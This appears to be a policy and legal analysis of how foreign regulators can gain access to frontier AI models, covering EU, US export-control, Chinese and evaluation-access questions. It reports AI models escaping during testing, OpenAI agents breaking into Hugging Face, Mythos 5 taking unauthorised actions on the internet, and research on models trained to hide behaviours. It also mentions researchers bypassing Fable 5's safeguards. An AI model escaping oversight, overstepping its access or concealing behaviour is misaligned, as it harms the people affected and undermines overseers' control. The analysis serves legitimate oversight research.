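In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their models' break-ins that summer, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, which summarises a report by Rapporteur. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

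By early December the Commission was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. Formal proceedings could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The models escaped during testing, before the companies had put them on the EU market, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before that point. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly doesn't apply to such activity and that its drafters had not foreseen rogue agents escaping from tests. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act "in the testing phase" but could do so once an escaped model affected the EU market. Bot Mutiny, which reports both statements, adds that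 the Hugging Face incident affected customers in the EU.

People familiar with the matter gave Bloomberg a somewhat different theory, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 of the Act gives this some support, because it obliges developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. Scannell can answer that this duty begins only when a model reaches the market, because the exemption covers the whole Act. The wording allows either reading, and no court has ruled on it.

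If the Commission's reading prevails, its requests could cover unreleased models, including experimental ones whose abilities the developer has barely begun to measure. If Scannell is right, a developer can avoid such requests for a model by not offering it in Europe.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also applies to foreign companies whose AI affects the country's market or users. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must assess the risks and send the results to the science ministry. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country. The ministry can demand documents and inspect premises when it suspects a violation. But the highest fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, so a foreign developer risks far less by refusing than it would in the EU.

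China has regulated generative AI services since August 2023 under its Interim Measures, issued by its internet regulator and six other government bodies. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exclude research that the public cannot use. The provider of a service that could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. The provider submits its own assessment, its rules for labeling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Much of the testing concerns political content, though it also covers discrimination, privacy and other harms.

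The filing doesn't require the company to hand over its weights. During an inspection, however, officials can ask about the source, size and type of the training data and about how the algorithm works. The company must also give them "necessary" technical and data support, and the Interim Measures set no clear limit on it. Officials must keep commercial secrets confidential, but this does little to reassure a US developer that fears the Chinese state itself.

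The leading US developers don't offer their models in mainland China, so they haven't had to decide whether to comply. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the regulator can have it blocked. China's rules also weaken BSA's argument about precedent, because Beijing gave itself an open-ended power to demand technical help three years before the EU listed weights in its regulation.

The EU's demands also apply to Chinese developers. Many of them publish their weights, so the Commission can download those models, while it would have to demand the weights from OpenAI or Anthropic. A Chinese developer of a model with systemic risk would still have to give the Commission its technical file, including unpublished training methods and test results.

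## Laws that restrict disclosure abroad

A developer may need its own government's permission before showing the Commission its training methods or weights. For US developers, the main obstacle is the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. The regulations cover goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Most exports don't need a licence. Whether a particular export does depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the purpose.

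### Exports that never leave the country

BIS rules define an export as sending an item out of the United States in any manner, including by electronic transmission. Copying a model's weights to a server in Brussels would fit this definition.

Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is called a deemed export. The law treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or an organisation incorporated outside the United States. A conversation can be a release, and so can letting someone look at an item, if doing so reveals the technology or source code. Showing a French official a model's training code on a screen in San Francisco could therefore count as an export to France, even if the official takes nothing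 home.

Similar rules apply after the technology has left the US. If officials in Brussels showed controlled US source code to an Italian expert, that would count as a "deemed reexport" to Italy unless an exception applied. The Commission recruits from 27 countries, so a licence that covered only Belgium might not cover its whole team.

Companies normally find out whether they need a licence by looking up their product on a public list. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also inform a single company by letter that a particular transaction now needs a licence. These "is informed" letters take effect at once, without public consultation. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that BIS used them in 2025 to restrict Nvidia's sales of some products to China.

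### The letter of 12 June 2026

On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to have a licence to give any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. The two share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was on general sale. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending computer systems.

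The letter also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply and could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the result enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and already known, and said that other public models could find them too. Anthropic later reported that every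 model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the exploit. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts backed the company in an open letter. The public evidence favors Anthropic's technical argument, but the government never published its own assessment.

### Two legal grounds for a worldwide ban

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick based the letter partly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used that power before, in a report carried by Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

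Lutnick's other ground was section 744.22, a BIS regulation on foreign military intelligence. The bureau can require a licence under this section where it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of China, Russia or certain other countries. It reviews applications for these licences with a presumption of denial.

The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the letter applied to every foreigner, so even a Canadian lawyer lost access. The letter left Americans free to use the models, and a Chinese intelligence service could pose as an American customer. This weakens the argument Commerce could have made for covering every foreigner, that such a service can pose as a customer from anywhere.

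The Act requires the department to follow an interagency and public notice process before it uses its power to identify a technology as "emerging". In a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether the department had followed that process and whether it had tested other developers' models against the same standard.

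European regulators lost access under the order, and many Europeans suspected that Washington had aimed it at them. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode*, a commentary from an association of privacy professionals, argues that the ban on foreigners was more likely a by-product of the only legal tool immediately available. This seems plausible, since export law distinguishes between foreigners and Americans but has no obvious way to recall an unsafe product at home.

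### Is using a model an export?

Anthropic's weights stayed on its servers throughout, and foreign customers had only sent prompts and received answers. The letter therefore depended on treating remote use of a model as a release of technology, although BIS had taken a different view of remote computing for 17 years.

In an official opinion, BIS (2009) advised that a company does not export anything by providing computing power over a network, because it ships no software or technology to the user. The provider therefore need not ask about customers' nationality. According to Learn Export Compliance's *What happens in the cloud stays in the cloud*, BIS concluded in a 2011 opinion that a provider does not make a deemed export of customers' data when foreign staff maintain the servers that hold it.

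The third opinion deals with the situation closest to a foreign regulator's. A company asked whether foreign government users needed a licence to run encryption software on a US server without downloading it. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) answered that they didn't, since no software had left the country. But it added that there might still be an export of technology.

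That reservation gives Commerce its best argument. Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, if they contain information needed to build or use a controlled item such as equipment for cyberattacks. This would justify restricting those answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if the model's filters could not block them, the point on which Anthropic and the government disagreed.

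Commerce might also argue that customers can extract a model's abilities by distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer turns into object code it can run. Engineers can sometimes recover source code from object code, with difficulty, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. It would be odd if the possibility of laborious copying counted as a release for models but not for software. However, distillation is probably easier than recovering source code, as the Alpaca experiment suggests, so the comparison doesn't settle the matter.

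Congress apparently assumes that BIS lacks this power. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The bill would be largely unnecessary if existing law already covered such use.

The weights raise fewer doubts, because anyone who receives them has the working model. The Biden administration added the weights of advanced closed models to the control list in January 2025. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. It does not enforce the rule, but the published regulations still contain a provision on weights.

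### The lawsuit and the reversal

Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It asked the court to set aside the order (TNW, 2026), arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Legion dropped the case in July after its staff regained access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) from Spencer Fane, Legion's law firm. No court ruled on whether using a model is an export.

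Commerce had meanwhile relaxed the order in two steps. Press accounts differ on the dates, partly because some use the dates of the government's decisions and others use the dates when users regained access to the models. The following sequence is based on Anthropic's announcements and Lutnick's letters.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | On general sale | Released to selected partners |
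| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | No change | Licence requirement dropped for listed organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff |
| 30 June | Licence requirement lifted | Licence requirement lifted for all |
| 1 July | Back on sale worldwide | Back for a set of US organisations; foreign partners still waiting |

In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick kept the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter of 30 June also came with conditions. Anthropic had promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce can reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks these promises or if "circumstances change", according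 to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The letter does not define what would count as a change or provide for a hearing.

### Who abroad could test which model in 2026

In April, Britain's AI Security Institute became the only foreign government body to test the first version of Mythos, called Mythos Preview.

OpenAI offered the European Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity specialists. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier welcomed the company's transparency, but the Commission had not yet decided whether ENISA, the AI Office or another department would receive the access. The Commission had also held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested access to that model, Regnier avoided the question, The Decoder reported.

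Early in June, after weeks of talks, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos. The EU lost that access within days because of the order of 12 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that Cisco and the security firm Dragos kept Mythos Preview while ENISA was cut off. The order named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so it did not apply to the older preview.

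ENISA began testing Mythos 5 on 10 September, ten weeks after Commerce lifted the controls. On 30 June Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the US government on access for foreign partners, which may explain part of the delay. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* offers another possible reason, that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. ENISA cannot fine developers under the AI Act, which may have made Anthropic more willing to give it access.

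Anthropic had already released a newer model, Mythos 5.1, to approved partners on 1 September, but ENISA did not have it, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The British institute, which had been first in April, reportedly did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release either. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says, citing the Financial Times, that this was the first major model withheld from the institute before launch, though comparable US organisations had access. British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies. Anthropic has given no public reason. The June order had lapsed two months earlier, so no known US rule prevented the company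 from sharing the model. The terms of its promises to Commerce remain undisclosed, and it is unclear whether they played a part.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute saw the decision as the start of a trend in which Washington treats its lead in AI as a security asset and becomes less willing to share it with foreign institutes. But the British government pointed out, in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, that the British testing institute had tested GPT-6 Astra ahead of its public release just the week before. One withheld model is weak evidence of a policy, but it shows that an ally can lose access without any legal prohibition, because the British institute has no power to demand it.

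### China's export rules and Data Security Law

China also restricts technology exports. The government publishes a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export and others they may export only with a licence. In August 2020 it added several kinds of AI to the second group, including software that recommends content to people based on data about them.

China's licensing rules cover technology that a company transfers abroad through trade, investment or technical cooperation. They don't clearly cover a model that a developer is legally compelled to give to a foreign regulator, so the developer would be wise to ask the Chinese authorities first whether it needs a licence.

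China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, also restricts what a Chinese developer can give a foreign regulator. Article 36 forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without Chinese authorities' approval. The law doesn't define "law enforcement", but the Chinese term commonly includes administrative agencies, so the AI Office would probably count. An institute that tests models by agreement and cannot punish anyone could more plausibly argue that the article doesn't cover it, although the export rules could still apply.

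Article 36 applies regardless of how sensitive the data is. A Chinese developer would need approval to send the Commission even a routine safety report stored on its servers in China, while an American developer could normally send such a report without approval. An organisation that breaks the rule faces a fine of up to 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000) and can lose its business licence in serious cases.

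### When Brussels demands what Washington forbids

The US developer in the earlier example has a model that may be able to break into company networks unaided. Suppose the Commission uses its powers under the AI Act to demand that the developer put the weights on a machine in Brussels within 30 days, and Commerce has already sent the developer a letter like the one of 12 June. The US regulations cover such a conflict in two sentences, under which obeying either US or foreign law doesn't excuse a company from obeying the other.

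What the developer may do depends on whether such a letter is in force, and on what exactly it gives the Commission.

| What the developer provides | With no letter in force | Under a letter like that of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of tests run by its own US staff | Normally no licence | Probably no licence, unless the results contain controlled technology |
| Testing by EU officials through an API | No licence, according to the 2009 and 2014 opinions | Licence |
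| Inspection by EU officials at its US offices | Licence only if they see controlled technology or source code | Licence |
| Weights sent to Brussels | Probably no licence, while the 2025 rule goes unenforced | Licence |

With no letter in force, the developer could probably comply in full. Because the provision on weights remains, a prudent company would first ask BIS to confirm in writing that it can. That request might prompt BIS to issue a letter.

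A developer subject to a letter can't avoid the licence requirement by flying the inspectors to California, because showing them the model there would be a deemed export. Already running the model in a European data centre doesn't avoid it either. Giving an item to a new user in the same foreign country counts as a transfer, and the June letter required a licence for transfers too.

The developer can lawfully apply for a licence and ask the Commission to extend its deadline. If Commerce relied on the military intelligence rule, it would start from a presumption of denial. But it could also exempt the AI Office by name, as it did the listed organisations on 26 June. Anthropic said all the organisations approved that day were American, so exempting a foreign regulator would go further.

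The developer could also propose that the Commission appoint an expert who is a US citizen and would work in the United States. Showing the model to that person would not normally be a deemed export. The expert could then send the Commission a conclusion without the technical detail behind it. However, Commerce might regard someone working for a foreign government as a channel to that government, and the Commission is free to reject the proposal.

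If these efforts fail, the developer has to choose which law to break. Handing over the weights without a licence could bring criminal fines of up to $1 million per violation and up to 20 years in prison for the individuals responsible. BIS can also impose civil penalties and bar the company from exporting. If a large company refuses the Commission, it could be fined more than a billion euros and lose the European market for that model. The European fine is far larger but carries no prison term, and a US company would almost certainly obey US law.

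The company's lawyers could then argue in Europe that it had no choice. The AI Act gives this argument some support, since it allows fines only for intentional or negligent conduct and requires them to be proportionate. No European court has decided whether a foreign prohibition excuses a refusal under the Act. A heavy fine would punish the company for its government's decision, but leniency would let the US government block the examination of any American model. The Commission may prefer taking the model off the market to imposing a fine, since it can do so without the US government's permission.

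The developer could also challenge the US order, but Congress has exempted export control decisions from the statute normally used to sue federal agencies. The developer would have to argue, as Legion did, that Commerce had no authority to issue the order. That argument is fairly strong for API access but much weaker for weights, so the developer's best chance of a lawful compromise is to persuade the Commission to test the model remotely.

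A Chinese developer that had already published its weights would face a similar conflict over its technical file, which it could not send out of China without approval. The maximum Chinese fine is much smaller than the European one, but the Chinese government can close the company down.

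## The argument for refusing access, premise by premise

Arms inspectors have long faced a similar problem. They have to see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may also help an attacker. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, blame this trade-off for the failure of many attempts to limit weapons.

### A minimum and a maximum for transparency

Their model has two states, one that could secretly build weapons and one that would monitor it. The first state stays honest only if cheating would probably cost it more than it gained, so monitoring must have some minimum chance of catching it. But monitoring can also reveal other secrets, such as the weak points of a military base. If it reveals too many, the monitoring state does better by exploiting them than by keeping the agreement. An agreement therefore needs a level of openness that respects both limits:

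minimum transparency ≤ openness ≤ maximum secure openness

Coe and Vaynman measure openness by the chance that monitoring detects cheating. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a state receives benefits worth 10 from an agreement but loses them if it is caught cheating, and cheating brings an expected gain of 3. To deter cheating, the chance of detection must be at least 30 per cent. If inspections become dangerous to the inspected state once that chance exceeds 20 per cent, no agreement is possible. If they stay safe up to 50 per cent, any level between 30 and 50 per cent will work.

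A safeguard helps by lowering the minimum or raising the maximum. For AI, a heavier fine for deceiving a regulator would lower the minimum, because a smaller chance of being caught would deter a developer with more to lose. Keeping the weights on the developer's machines would raise the maximum, because the regulator could learn more before the exposure became dangerous.

The gap between the limits depends partly on which other secrets are "colocated" with the thing under inspection. Coe and Vaynman contrast a ban on producing nuclear material, which inspectors can check at a few large plants, with a ban on turning it into bombs, which could require inspecting many military bases. Frontier AI looks more like the second case, because a tester given full access to a model's internals to check its safeguards also gets its weights. Civilian and military uses of AI are also hard to tell apart.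 *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) says this makes arms control for AI in general unlikely to succeed, though it gives a better chance to controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

States can sometimes avoid the problem by watching from outside. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which their spies could count without inspections. Similarly, a regulator can test a publicly sold model as an ordinary customer.

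The theory fits a rival's regulator fairly well, because the rival state may itself exploit what it learns, as the US did when it used UN inspections in Iraq for spying. An allied regulator is less likely to do this. With an ally, the main danger is that a third party steals the information from the regulator. The theory leaves out this risk, and better security at the regulator can raise the maximum access that is safe to give.

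### The case for refusal

A developer or government that refuses a foreign regulator on security grounds needs four claims to be true:

1. The information would do serious harm in a rival's hands.
2. Giving it to the regulator would materially raise the chance that a rival gets it.
3. No form of access would meet the regulator's need without that risk.
4. The harm outweighs the benefit of foreign oversight.

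The argument fails if any of its premises is false. A premise may also hold for some of the material (weights, training methods and test results) but not all of it, so a good reason to withhold one may not justify withholding another.

### How long the secrets stay valuable

Stolen weights are worth less to a rival that can soon download an equally good model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimated how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones on 3 December. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's Fable 5.1, a publicly available closed model, had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

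Other estimates are mostly longer. The research institute Epoch AI keeps a list of its own in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, has also measured the gap, as has Britain's AI Security Institute in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Date | Source | Abilities tested | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
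| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | About 3 months |
| April 2026 | CAISI | General (DeepSeek V4 Pro only) | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General | About 3 months |

The tests differ too much for the table to show a trend. On its own cyber tests, AISI found that the gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and had since narrowed.

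Rivals can also do a good deal of harm with models they can download, without stealing anything from a regulator. Epoch AI reported in October that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

But a few months can matter a great deal in computer security. AISI describes the delay as time for defenders with access to the strongest closed models to prepare before similar abilities spread without the same safeguards. Someone who stole the weights on release day could start attacking at once. The averages may also understate the gap on the hardest tasks. In a joint test by British and American government testers, an earlier model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks, The Decoder reported.

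Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a developer finishes a model three months before releasing it, a thief could be about six months ahead of the best open-weight model instead of three. Training methods and attacks on widely used encryption can stay valuable even longer.

The claim that a leak would cause serious harm is strong for an unreleased model or a cryptographic discovery, but much weaker for the weights of a model that has been on sale for half a year. A developer could wait before giving an allied regulator access. The delay would reduce what a thief could gain from the regulator, but by then people may already have suffered harm that the tests could have prevented.

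A rival's regulator would gain those months directly. A rival with strong AI companies might gain less from an old model's weights than from the methods used to train it.

### How much risk a regulator adds

Suppose thieves have a 5 per cent chance of stealing a model's weights from its developer in any given year. The developer then sends a copy to an allied regulator, which has an independent 2 per cent chance of losing it. With these invented figures:

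- Chance that neither copy escapes: 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931
- Chance that at least one escapes: 1 − 0.931 = 0.069, or 6.9 per cent

The regulator has added only 1.9 percentage points to the original risk, but that is an increase of more than a third, so the developer has a reasonable complaint.

If the developer keeps the only copy of the model and lets the regulator test it over a network, most of the extra risk disappears. An intruder might still get into the developer's servers through the regulator's account. If this adds an independent 0.1 per cent chance of theft, the total chance is 5.1 per cent.

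An examination could even reduce the risk. If the regulator found a security flaw, and fixing it cut the developer's own risk from 5 to 3 per cent, the total risk would be 4.9 per cent even with a copy of the model at the regulator. This is a reason to let regulators examine a developer's security as well as its model.

The 5 per cent may already cover many sites. The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* notes that Anthropic's models are widely available on Google, Amazon and Microsoft cloud services, and infers that the weights sit in many ordinary data centres. If so, adding one more well-guarded site would be a smaller change than it sounds, though a regulator, unlike a cloud company, may have no contract with the developer.

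Testing carries risks besides theft. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. The testers had removed the model's cyber safeguards and deliberately given it internet access. Disconnecting the test environment from the internet would have prevented this, but keeping the weights at the developer would not have been enough by itself.

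The sum is useless when a rival's regulator receives a copy, because the rival then certainly has the weights. If the rival's officials instead test the model over a network, they get every answer it gives them but not the weights, so the developer has to consider whether the answers themselves are dangerous.

### Are developers safer custodians?

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral used AI agents to get into Anthropic's business systems. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the agents went through third-party software and needed less than 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reported that they found paths into the company's sales, human resources and IT systems.

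The exposed material included meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and Slack messages. According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), Anthropic said the intruders had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic also said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had closed the access the same day.

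The intrusion is poor evidence that Anthropic guards its weights badly. If anything, it suggests that the company keeps them separate from its office systems. The intrusion is more worrying for process knowledge, because employees discuss their work in meetings and messages. However, nobody has reported that Cathedral found any training secrets.

Outsiders had apparently gained access to an Anthropic model itself in April. The company investigated a report that members of a private online forum had used Mythos Preview through a system meant for its vendors. One of them had access through a job at an Anthropic contractor, according to a Bloomberg account cited in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*. Using the model is much less serious than having its weights, but Anthropic had withheld it from the public because of what users might do with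 it.

Neither incident means that a regulator would keep the model safer. Regulators also have contractors and office software, and hackers stole vaccine documents from the European Medicines Agency in 2020. A developer has stronger commercial reasons to protect its own model and usually more engineers to do it. But the incidents do undermine any argument that ignores the developer's own risk. An allied regulator could reasonably ask for its defences to be compared with the developer's. A rival country's regulator might have excellent defences against outsiders, but these wouldn't stop that country's own government from taking the model.

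### Whether any form of access is safe enough

The premise that no form of access will work is the most sweeping of the four, since a single workable method would refute it. AISI's comparison of open and closed models comes close to refuting it for one important question, how well a model can attack computer networks.

AISI gave the models 70 short cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each. It also ran them through simulated attacks on company networks, including a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI could compare several closed models this way, even though it describes such models as accessible only through interfaces their developers control. A regulator with the same skills could learn a great deal about a model's cyber abilities without holding a copy.

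A defender of refusal can answer that regulators have other questions. When a model stopped partway through a simulated attack, AISI could not tell from the record whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. AISI also says that some safety research, including some of its own, requires access to the weights, but even then the weights can stay on the developer's machines.

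For allied regulators, the claim is false as a general rule. It may hold for a particular test that nobody has found a safe way to run, so a developer that relies on the claim should have to name the test.

The claim is stronger against a rival. A rival that learned how a model breaks into networks could use that knowledge to attack others, even if the developer kept the weights secure. The developer could still give a general warning or a list of flaws to repair, or let the regulator test the model on harmless tasks.

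### What foreign oversight is worth

Europeans live with the risks of models built by companies that answer mainly to the US government, so they can fairly claim that someone accountable to them should check those models. American testing may protect them too, but they have no control over it. According to Chatham House, the US executive order of 2 June 2026 only asked companies to volunteer models for 30 days of testing before release.

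Secrecy also protects Europeans, because a thief could use a stolen model to attack a hospital in Lyon as easily as one in Boston. In the earlier calculation, a copy at the regulator added 1.9 percentage points to the yearly risk of theft. Sending the copy would be worthwhile only if the harm prevented by examining it exceeded about 1.9% of the harm a theft would cause. If the regulator tested the model over a network instead, the threshold would fall to about 0.1%. Nobody has measured either harm, but the second threshold is low enough that useful tests by an allied regulator would probably meet it.

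Some critics suspect that security is a pretext for protecting an American lead. Chatham House describes US policy as protectionist and argues that shutting out allied testing institutes weakens the evidence needed in a shared crisis. The first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 in June were all American, which is consistent with that suspicion, but also with a hurried government starting with the companies it knew best.

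The scope of a refusal is a better sign of its motive. A developer that sells a model in Europe can't plausibly cite security as a reason to deny the regulator access that any customer can buy. It has a much better case for withholding the weights of an unreleased model. If a government won't explain its restrictions to an ally even in confidence, the ally has little reason to believe that they are for security.

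Unexplained restrictions may also damage the security they are meant to protect. University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) presents a white paper by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, who compare AI with satellite navigation. Europe, Russia and China invested in their own systems because the United States might deny them its GPS signal. Allies that fear a "foreign kill switch" on AI might likewise build their own models, over which Washington would have less control. Woodward and Rogoyski don't expect Britain to build a frontier model, however. They recommend running frontier models locally and negotiating guarantees of access between governments.

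An American model can also harm people in China, and their claim to protection is no weaker than a European's. But unlike sharing with a European regulator, giving the Chinese government the model's secrets would itself cause the transfer that the US fears. Still, the two countries share some dangers. In a statement on open-weight models, Anthropic argues that testing must be global to be effective, and that limited cooperation with China against AI-enabled biological weapons may be possible because it serves China's interests too. The two governments could agree on safety tests and exchange only the results, but each would need a way to check that the other had run the tests honestly.

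## How much access an evaluation needs

A regulator that doesn't want to rely on other people's results has to run its own tests, and how much access those tests need depends on what it wants to find out. The early debate over releasing AI models was mostly about which information developers should publish. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argued that it should instead be about how outsiders may use a model. A developer can let outsiders use a model without giving them the model file, which they could copy.

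Shevlane named this structured access. It also requires the developer to stop users from getting around the limits on use by altering or rebuilding the model. OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users could reach only through a website or an API, was an early example. Publishing part of a model works less well. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT gave offensive answers, so they published it without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users couldn't generate text with it unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model.

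Shevlane was mainly concerned with misuse by customers. For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed 66 papers and interviewed 12 researchers to find out what access safety researchers need. They found that prompts and replies were enough for many evaluations of the time, though perhaps not for evaluations of future models. Eight of the 12 researchers complained that they knew too little about the models they studied. One published paper had attributed a model's behaviour to a training method that the developer turned out not to have used.

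### What evaluators receive

Charnock and colleagues treat time as a third part of access, alongside the model and the written information about it. They turn the pairing of access and information described earlier into three levels:

- Level 1 (black-box) suits minor updates or models that pose little risk.
- Level 2 (grey-box) suits models with a large jump in ability.
- Level 3 (white-box) suits cases where the decision to release a model depends on the result.

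The evaluator gets at least 20 working days at the two lower levels and longer at the third. Twenty days is also the appropriate period for most evaluations under the EU's Code of Practice.

In practice evaluators have had much less time. In 2025, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. By January 2026, developers had provided parts of level 2, such as fine-tuning and word probabilities, but Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Evaluators have also received little information. When METR evaluated an OpenAI model, OpenAI told METR that its own findings didn't contradict METR's, but METR could not check this against the underlying results.

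Outside investigators still get limited access, even after serious incidents. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, METR carried out the only outside investigation. As Goyal, Cen and Ho report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

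*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses an external regulator as the typical example of an investigator who sees only a model's inputs and outputs and needs the owner's cooperation for anything more. The European Commission can now compel that cooperation, so it has to decide when deeper access is worth demanding.

### Whether prompts and replies are enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known case for giving auditors more than black-box access. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so a black-box tester has to guess which ones matter. The tester can show that a failure exists but can't rule one out. A developer that knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

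An evaluator with access to a model's internals can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, or look for signs that it represents a particular concept. Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that safety training suppressed but did not remove.

Casper and colleagues also listed which techniques each kind of access permits. Testers who can run any analysis they like on a model's internals through an interface can do everything on the list that full white-box access allows, except copy the model's parameters. The paper's argument therefore supports deep access but gives a regulator little reason to demand its own copy of the weights.

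Google had taken the opposite view in 2021, while lobbying the EU over the draft AI Act. It said there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues called the claim unsubstantiated. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, took a middle position. They considered black-box access the minimum an auditor needs, and well suited to AI because an auditor can easily query a model repeatedly.

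Newer experiments give Google's view some support. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), a team that included Anthropic staff, trained 56 versions of an open-weight model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

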